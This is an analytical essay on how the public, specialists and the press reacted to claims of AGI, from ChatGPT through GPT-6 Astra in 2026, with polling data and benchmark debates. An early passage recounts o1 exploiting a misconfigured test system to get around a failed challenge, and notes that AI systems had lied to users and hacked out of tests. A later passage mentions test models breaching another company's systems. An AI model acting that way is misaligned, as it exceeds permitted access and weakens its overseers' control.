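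The paper appeared at the end of March 2025. Science and technology sites such as Live Science and Futurism covered it, but it never became a major story. Two days later President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, news that would have kept almost any study off the front pages. No pollster seems to have asked people whether they had heard of the paper.

So neither event matches Altman's account. If the Turing test was passed in Jones and Bergen's experiment, the wider public did not freak out for even a week. If it was passed by ChatGPT, the excitement lasted far longer than two weeks. Use kept growing for years, and Americans stayed warier of AI than they had been before. Altman seems to have had something like ChatGPT in mind. He told Stratechery that he had held GPT-4 back from the first release because GPT-4 and a chat window together would have felt like passing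 the test. But in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he traced the first glimmer of a "spiritual Turing test" to GPT-3, released in 2020. He also told a16z that people had not cared about AGI before ChatGPT, "and then all of a sudden they really cared".

He was right that people adapt. But the precedent suggests that they ignore a formal milestone and respond to a product they can use themselves, which differs from the predicted two-week panic.

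### o1, o3 and GPT-5

Three OpenAI releases in these years tested the forecast on a smaller scale. In September 2024 the company released an early version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that the new type of model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Specialists considered it a major advance, but the wider public barely reacted. Most people couldn't have tried it, because OpenAI offered it only to paying users and limited them to 30 messages a week.

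In one safety test, OpenAI asked o1 to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of text, but the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the text.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, discussed the case in an essay that month. He wrote that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users, try to edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these, but nobody was very frightened, because each case looked minor or silly when examined. The o1 model, for instance, had only done what its testers asked, in a way they hadn't planned. Alexander worried that people would have an equally good excuse to dismiss each new sign, though he didn't think they were foolish to dismiss these. Yudkowsky had argued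 that no milestone would work as a fire alarm, and Alexander was describing how people might ignore a long series of smaller warnings.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of roughly o1's ability. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Altman told Stratechery that the model's ability did not explain the attention. DeepSeek had given the model away and let users see its reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's. Surprise that a Chinese company had caught up, apparently at low cost, presumably mattered at least as much. Most people first noticed reasoning models about four months after specialists did.

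On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he suggested that readers ask it lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He added that AGI was "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and he did not expect the stock market to react. The next day, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI, since on a vast range of topics it "wipes the floor with the humans".

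Many specialists did refuse. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited a set of puzzles that tests whether a model can handle problems unlike any it has seen. It argued that such a low score showed o3 wasn't AGI, though a high score wouldn't prove that a model was. By December OpenAI's newest model scored over 50% on the puzzles. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025).

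This dispute took place almost entirely on blogs and social media, which weakly supports Cowen's view that a claim of AGI is not a social event. The support is weak because Cowen was an economist speaking for himself, and OpenAI had not claimed that o3 was AGI.

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was a fairer test. OpenAI gave it to everyone, including free users, when ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users. Altman had built up expectations and compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between quick and careful answers made the model seem worse than it was. But the loudest complaints came from the many people who missed the warm, flattering manner of the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. That month the cartoon *South Park* devoted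 an episode to chatbots that flatter their users.

Specialists were disappointed for other reasons. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines*, Mowshowitz said progress was still on trend, but he now expected AGI somewhat later because there had been no very large jump in ability. One of the a16z hosts told Altman that people on Twitter had become less convinced that AGI was near.

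So the public did notice GPT-5, but as a change to a product they were attached to, and many cared more about its personality than about whether it could reason. Altman described a related gap to a16z. He said that most of the world was still thinking about what ChatGPT could do, that programmers who used OpenAI's coding tool Codex thought those people had no idea what was going on, and that a few scientists thought the same of the programmers.

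### Why real AGI might feel different

All of these cases involve systems that most specialists didn't regard as AGI. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues in *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, a November 2024 essay, that these cases therefore provide little evidence of how people would respond to AGI.

People mostly don't fear chatbots, he points out, even though they readily see faces in clouds and intentions in their pets. He thinks they have good reason. The chatbots of 2024 only acted when someone wrote to them, had no lasting goals and could do little in the world, so nobody wondered what they were planning. A system with "agency, goals, and persistence" would have the traits that make people wary of other people. Others go further, saying that today's models need someone to manage them and give them carefully designed tasks, while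 real AGI would push a job forward by itself, and that anyone using the two side by side would see the difference at once.

Herd thinks most people would not have to work this out for themselves, because a few would take the new systems seriously and tell their friends how uneasy they felt, and that alarm could spread as it did with Covid. He also expects many experts to change their minds, because he thinks most of those who dismiss the danger simply don't believe AGI will come soon.

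Herd's argument is a good reason not to read too much into the reception of o1 or GPT-5. It explains how people could be calm about chatbots without being indifferent to AGI, and why they say in surveys that AI smarter than humans sounds dangerous. But Herd calls his essay "somewhat dashed off" and offers no data on how people react to systems that act by themselves.

The comparison with Covid is also weaker than it looks. The virus was killing people, and governments closed schools and workplaces within weeks, so people didn't need a worried friend to convince them. An AI agent that books holidays and answers email might seem more like a person to its owner, but also more useful. Companies can also make agents independent gradually, for example by allowing an hour of unsupervised work one year and a day the next. If they do, nobody will compare the old and new systems side by side, and people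 may get used to agents as they got used to chatbots.

The argument may also be impossible to disprove. If every muted reaction shows only that the system wasn't real AGI, then no muted reaction can count against the argument. Altman's forecast is similarly hard to disprove, since he could say after any outcry that the serious changes will come later, with superintelligence.

### What would tell the two views apart

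Altman and Herd both expected a muted response to the systems of 2024 and 2025, so the response in those years doesn't favor either forecast. They differ on how the public will respond once ordinary people have AI that works by itself for days, remembers what it was doing and pursues a goal without reminders. Herd's argument is about how such a system behaves, so whether anyone calls it AGI matters less.

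If Altman is right, searches and news coverage should jump when such systems appear and fall back within weeks, and the share of people who name AI as a top problem should return to its old level within months. If Herd is right, that share should stay clearly higher for a year or more. The rise should also start among people who use or work alongside the new systems, then spread to their acquaintances. If tens of millions of people had used such agents for a year and were no more worried than before, it would be hard to maintain that agency is what frightens people.

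Job losses would complicate the comparison, because a wave of layoffs could make AI a top concern even if nobody found it creepy. That would refute Altman's prediction about consequences, but it wouldn't show that AGI feels different in kind. Researchers would have to ask people why they were worried, and compare places or occupations that had the agents but no layoffs.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem with an experiment that randomly gives some people an agent that keeps its own goals and contacts them unprompted, and gives others an equally capable chatbot that only answers questions. A few weeks later, they could ask both groups an open-ended question about the problems facing the country or the world, without mentioning AI. If Herd is right, the people with the agent should name AI more often, whereas if Altman is right, any difference should fade as the novelty wears off.

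## Claims that AGI had already arrived, January to August 2026

Two months after Altman suggested that AGI had gone "whooshing by", four academics argued at length in the journal Nature that it had arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) appeared in early February as a comment, Nature's term for this kind of invited opinion piece. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. All four teach at the University of California, San Diego, where a different team had run the 2025 Turing test experiment.

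Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, also suggested that some models had already reached a kind of AGI, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). She noted that Claude could write code about as well as the company's top engineers. Anthropic sells Claude, so sceptics could discount her opinion as they had discounted Altman's, but it was harder to dismiss the professors for having a commercial interest.

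### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They break this into breadth, which means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which means doing well in those areas. They use clear cases to decide how much is enough, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at arithmetic. They accept that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

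In the university's own account of the article, Johnson says the four accept that a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, be ignorant of some fields, work quite differently from a brain and be no cleverer than people. They think it unfair to demand perfection or mastery of every field from a machine, because no living person has either.

They also think we should judge machines as we judge each other, by what they do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding. They sort the evidence into three levels:

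- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In their view, the best language models had reached the expert level. They did not require AGI to make a revolutionary discovery, because hardly any human has made one. They concluded that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved" (quoted in Duignan, 2026, *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*).

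They answer most objections by asking whether the critic would hold a person to the same standard. To the objection that language models make things up, they reply that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models need far more examples than a child does, but they argue that slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill any less real, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They say intelligence doesn't require a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we had only ever talked to it by radio. They also say it doesn't require acting unprompted, and cite the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

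### How much behaviour can prove

Some readers thought that Chen and three colleagues had changed their definition of AGI halfway through. Daniel Story, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that they first define it as the ability to do almost everything a human mind can do, which includes controlling a body. Yet they accuse critics who bring up bodies of bias towards humans. The objection is fair. They could drop the opening definition and require only breadth and depth, but then AGI would have arrived partly because the standard is lower.

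Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus made a similar complaint on historical grounds in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, and published a short version in Nature. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist, Capraro studies human behaviour, and Marcus is the cognitive scientist who had mocked the claims about LaMDA and o3. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good scores on well-known tests are weak evidence of it because companies can train models on the tests or on very similar material.

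In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident verdicts. So people and models can reach the same answer by different processes, and the difference matters in cases that the test leaves out.

Other parts of their reply are weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and using it fits poorly with their own complaint that other people define AGI in economic terms. They also play down the open mathematical problems that AI had solved by then, describing them as obscure and solvable with known techniques. That argument is less convincing now that AI has solved much harder problems.

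In *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay about language models in general, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a better reason to distrust the tests. Exams for humans rely on assumptions about the candidate, such as not having memorised large parts of the internet. In people, one skill is also a good guide to related skills, so someone who can do advanced mathematics can also count fruit. Mitchell describes a test in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size is irrelevant and the answer is 190, yet adding such details made several models do dramatically worse. Those models were older than the ones Chen and colleagues had in mind, and newer ones may not make this mistake. Her general point still applies, though. If the same exam result means different things for a person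 and a model, it isn't obviously fair to hold both to the same standard.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to relying on behaviour at all. His argument used essentially the same look-up table that Ned Block had imagined in 1981. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition.

Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more persuasive. A quick glance in a grocery shop is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, unless you know that many people have spent years making convincing fakes. Engineers built language models to write as people do, so in Maudlin's view their writing is weaker evidence of what is behind it than a person's would be. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise called it circular to evaluate a system with the tests used to build it. This objection works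 well against evidence from conversation but less well against code or proofs, as Salvaggio partly concedes, because code either runs or doesn't, whoever wrote it.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argued that the comparison between people and models is unequal. We explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we don't fully know how minds produce it, and we have no other explanation. Language models, Vannacci argued, are different because we know that engineers built them to predict text, which explains what they do without assuming they understand anything. Vannacci would accept a machine as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learned, and Bergen told Johnson that "we do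 not understand why we were successful".

The objection that matters most for public opinion concerns agency. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals when its situation changes and to pursue them. He found the line about the Oracle of Delphi far too quick. Chen and colleagues grant that the models of early 2026 did not set their own goals or start work unprompted. Seth Herd had expected people to be frightened by systems that did both. So even if Chen and colleagues are right that AGI had arrived, it was not the kind Herd thought would feel different, and a calm public would not count against his prediction.

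### Who discussed the Nature article

Philosophers discussed on their blogs whether AGI had already arrived. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew 51 responses. In the first, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini said that LLMs had had human-level intelligence for more than two years. The next person wrote "No, of course not", and the blog's host then asked for arguments only.

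One contributor doubted that a language model is a single thing that could be intelligent, since no natural boundary separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one user's conversation from another's. Somebody replied that he had been assuming that language models exist, "as opposed to in 1926". Another contributor cited law professors' finding that models decide cases more like students than like judges, because the models learn from written opinions and judges often have reasons that they don't write down.

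A few philosophers also thought Chen and colleagues had asked the wrong question. Kenny Easwaran noted on Daily Nous that Turing's 1950 paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing.

Most AI researchers seem to have disagreed with the article. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents published in May, states that very few researchers firmly believe that AGI has arrived, though it cites no survey. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system has general intelligence, because the available tests don't cover all of its requirements.

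No large general news outlet appears to have given the article much attention. The claim that AGI already existed, though published in one of the world's best-known scientific journals, therefore probably reached few people beyond philosophers, AI researchers and some readers interested in technology policy. The writer Jasmine Sun had predicted this kind of reaction in her 2025 essay *agi (disambiguation)*, although she expected a company to be the first to declare AGI. She wrote that people would argue about the declaration on Twitter and that the outside world would "look basically the same as the day before".

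### "AGI is here"

People who used AI every day were also concluding that AGI had arrived, for less philosophical reasons. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3. About two weeks later, a programmer posted *AGI is Here* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the risks of AI. As best he could recall, in 2018 he would have expected AGI to think, plan, achieve goals and attempt most tasks that a human can. He thought the new models clearly did the first three. He considered the fourth debatable because they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed that on a lack of robotics.

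He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to count as AGI. His main evidence was that, in his own work, he could ask more of the models than he would expect of a junior engineer.

Many of the replies were sceptical, even on a forum full of people who expected AGI. One commenter pointed out that the original poster was judging the models on programming, the job they were best at. Another wanted a model that could replace a junior office worker, and thought this was some way off because models needed help after tasks that would take a person about 12 hours and could not properly learn on the job. A third borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's image of hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say exactly when they entered it and would do better to ask when to rope themselves together.

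Commenters also disagreed about how the wider public would react to such an announcement. The programmer hoped it would make people pay attention. One reader feared it would underwhelm them and lead them to ignore the next warning. He preferred to show people what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, and found that progress alarming whether or not anyone called it AGI. Another wanted fewer such posts because he and a friend had found the constant alarm bad for their mental health.

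One reply came from outside this circle, from a former technology worker who didn't follow the debate about AGI and had created an account because a friend had forwarded the post in alarm. The newcomer complained that the post gave no examples and seemed to amount to its writer being scared, and asked what ordinary people were supposed to do. The programmer admitted that he was "freaking out" and had not tried to make a rigorous argument. The alarm spread roughly as Herd thought it would, but it stopped after one or two steps because people had nothing to act on.

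*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) reached a much wider audience that month. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted the essay on X, and Fortune reprinted it on February 11. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and to remember that the whole world had changed three weeks later. He thought AI was now at the same stage, when warnings sound overblown.

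The post reportedly got more than 80 million views. X counts a view whenever the post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people must have read the essay. CNBC interviewed Shumer, and Forbes published a critical response. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a rebuttal with nearly the same title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's tone and most of his conclusions irresponsible.

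Shumer mainly argued that working people should start using AI to understand what was coming. The Nature article was about what the word "intelligence" means. The difference in audience fits the finding in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about jobs move people more than abstract ones, although Shumer also wrote for a social network rather than a journal.

### Altman and the first weeks of Covid

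Altman made the same comparison two months later. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published proposals for how society should prepare for superintelligence, and he discussed them with colleagues in a video, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He recalled that in late January or early February 2020, the company's researchers had become obsessed with Covid. They checked the numbers daily, put copper on some door handles and planned to work from home, and a journalist made fun of them.

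One night, expecting a lockdown, he walked through San Francisco for several hours in a mask. He looked through the windows of bars and restaurants and saw people breathing in each other's faces. He and the one other masked man he met nodded to each other. He had not had that feeling so strongly again until now. He said that "the change has already happened" and that the models "have already hit some level", but that society had not digested it.

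He did not use the term AGI in this passage. The video drew little attention, with about 5,900 views on OpenAI's site at one point.

The comparison to Covid is hard to reconcile with his earlier forecasts that people would freak out for two weeks and that AGI would go whooshing by. He had also told a16z that "It won't actually be the singularity", according to Windows Central. A year after Covid's peak, a fifth of Americans still named it as the country's top problem. If AI follows the same course, the public will notice late but then stay concerned for a long time.

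Both forecasts could be true if people react little to an announcement of AGI but strongly some years later, when its effects reach them. But his prediction that AGI would change the world much less than people thought would still fail, since few people would say that about Covid.

Altman sounded calmer again in a later podcast, reported in TweakTown's *Sam Altman admits the AI boom hasn't had its 'iPhone moment' yet*. He put AI adoption at the "Palm Pilot stage", referring to a pocket computer that came out about ten years before the iPhone. He now expected slower and smoother change because people stick to old habits.

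Covid is good evidence for one part of Altman's story, that a small group can see a change coming before everyone else. But people remember early warnings that came true better than ones like Blake Lemoine's about LaMDA. Also, anyone could look up case numbers in 2020, whereas Altman was partly judging from models OpenAI had not released. Coogan had already disputed Shumer's version of the comparison in February, in *AI Is Not Covid*, a column for the technology show TBPN.

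The people in those restaurants changed their minds because of the virus itself, not because of a warning from technologists. If the comparison holds, the public will respond to AI when it disrupts their own lives, largely regardless of whether anyone has declared AGI.

In the same video, one of Altman's colleagues suggested that outsiders were slow to notice because AI improves over weeks and months, but many people try it only every half year or so. They use the chatbot's default model, don't know that a slower reasoning mode exists, see a few errors and conclude that little has changed. The idea that occasional users should be the most impressed by gradual progress therefore holds only if they try the best version.

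### What the public thought before September

Americans had become much more worried about AI by the spring of 2026, though probably not because of the arguments about AGI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. Of these, 38% were very concerned about AI and another 42% somewhat concerned. Several answers had moved sharply in less than a year:

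| Share of Americans | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |

Seven in ten respondents expected fewer jobs, but only three in ten workers were worried about their own. The share who felt AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21%, about the same as the year before. So concern had risen while most people's experience of AI had changed fairly little. The poll can't show whether the February claims contributed to the rise, because the previous poll was eleven months earlier.

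Half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. This counts against the view that the public fears AI because it doesn't understand it, although people may also read up on AI because they are worried.

In June, few likely voters considered AI a leading national issue. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 of them to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen, then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% and the first or second choice of 4%, while the cost of living was the first or second choice of 46%. Unlike Gallup's question, this one listed AI as an option, so forgetting about AI doesn't explain why so few people chose it.

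When Echelon asked the same voters about AI directly, 43% expected it to harm humanity and 36% expected it to help. An AI data centre in their community was opposed by 62%, more than the 57% who opposed a nuclear power plant. When Echelon described the data centre as serving online searches and video instead, opposition was 53%. Many of these voters disliked AI, some enough to oppose a data centre because of it, but voters considered other issues more pressing.

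In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had breached another company's systems. No poll isolates how this affected public opinion. The nearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. Since December 2022, it has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting, but treats "technology" as too vague to count.

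The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest survey, taken after what the organisation called the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. The organisation guesses that that summer's incidents and more capable AI caused the rise. The survey may also have come after OpenAI's September claims about AGI.

The ten-point rise from 24% to 34% is probably real, because with about 300 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of only around seven points. The true percentage at either date is much less certain. The participants came from Prolific, the website that supplied many of the judges for the 2025 Turing test, and people who earn money online may think about AI more than most. The organisation warns that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful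 by itself.

Although the question never mentions AI, it also prompts people to think about extinction over a whole century and give three answers. Someone who lists nuclear war, an asteroid and AI may not have worried about any of them that month. The survey is better evidence that more Americans connect AI with extinction than that the subject preoccupies them.

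## How specialists, the press and governments met the "AGI era", September to December 2026

Two days before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the term. He was the first guest on a new podcast, and Sources' *Trailer* advertised a September 1 conversation about the coming Astra models and the path to AGI. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said a declaration of AGI would have no significance at all. He also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would look at current models and agree.

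These remarks are compatible, since a vague word can apply to something without mattering much. They also fit Altman's forecast that AGI would go whooshing by. But he didn't say what the many people who thought AGI was "there" would be looking for, and his colleague soon stopped treating the term as irrelevant.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3. Its written announcement mostly listed practical uses, and the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* called it "very matter of fact". The talk of AGI came from Brockman, in a briefing for reporters. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome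 to the AGI era".

It is unclear which definition of AGI Brockman meant. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he said the model that crossed "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

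Brockman claimed that most people would accept some OpenAI model from around 2026 as AGI, but he did not name the model, the threshold or a test. The claim can still be tested, because it would be false if most people in 2030 still denied that any of these models was AGI. Like Turing's 1950 forecast, it is about what people will come to say. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads it as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, and points out that such a claim is hard to disprove.

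On Sunday, September 6, during a US holiday weekend, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number as 300,000.

In September, Huang didn't define AGI or mention the definition he had accepted earlier in the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", but added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). By Roytburg's count, the September declaration of AGI was Huang's third.

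### What the specialists disputed

Few of the specialists who replied denied that Astra was a big advance. Some doubted that it could do everything a person can, and others doubted that "AGI" was defined clearly enough for anyone to settle whether Astra qualified. Several questioned the two executives' commercial motives.

The most detailed reply came from the ARC Prize Foundation, on whose puzzles OpenAI had achieved its most striking result. Brockman had announced on launch day that the latest set, ARC-AGI-3, was "now saturated". The set consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and therefore counts how many actions a player needs. The foundation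 had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline.

Astra has two headline scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories so that it can continue playing. OpenAI also lets users set the model's reasoning effort.

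| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra solved nearly everything, even at low effort, when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The gap between the scores therefore seems to reflect what it could remember more than its ability to work out the games. Even the lower headline score was a large jump from the 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model, as reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

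With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it acknowledges that Astra's result contradicts this.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, where Astra managed less than two-thirds. Since ARC Prize stated its main reservation in advance, nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its criteria after seeing Astra's results. The criteria will still change, though. Bauschard reports that co-founder Mike Knoop sees invention as the major remaining gap, and that the next tests will focus on it.

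The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, took a broader approach in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on September 10, 2026. The paper begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the Nilsson employment test, in which it must be able to do the jobs that people are paid for.

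Many of these tests had not been run on Astra, and for Turing's test, the organisation had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test and 41.4% on another called AutomationBench. The comparison shows how little of the proposed evidence anyone had collected before Huang declared the matter closed. It doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, and the AGI Society points out that no test is generally accepted.

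Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had already drawn up ten tasks with Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, and had said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

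Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of these tasks describe superintelligence. It has a point about the screenplay, since hardly any well-educated adult could write one. But its own verdict, that AGI is here and "barely competent", is also shaky. In August 2025 Forrester had required AGI to learn by itself, collaborate and build tools, and it now judged Astra just over the threshold on two of the three. It also expected this first stage of AGI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a low standard for general intelligence.

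Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disputed Astra's capability most directly. He told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also thought that ARC-AGI-3 measured only one part of intelligence and that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the term AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. She said AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", which a higher score could not resolve.

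Her objection came closest to a philosophical reply. Professional philosophers had argued at length about the Nature article in February, but they seem to have published little about Astra. They may have felt they had already had the argument, and neither Brockman nor Huang gave them much to analyse.

Ben Goertzel, who was promoting AGI when most researchers thought the idea was crazy, had tried Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do whatever an accomplished AI researcher can do would easily pass most definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that the standard had risen because many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious.

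Many of the replies also questioned the motives behind the claims. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and the same suspicion appears in the headlines of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but thought it far from meaningless to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, described an army of fake accounts that attacked sceptics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and asserted without evidence that companies had surely organised some of the attacks.

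The suspicion was reasonable. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but when the person making the claim gives no definition or test, listeners have little to judge except whether that person is reliable.

### How far the claim travelled

Outlets that had not covered the Nature article reported Huang's post. On September 7, KFYI, a talk radio station in Phoenix, Arizona, published *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) on its website, with "ai-assisted" among the item's keywords. Times of Oman published *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) the same day. Fox Business followed on September 8 with *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). The Washington Examiner, a political news outlet, also covered the post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’*, which described AGI as a vague term.

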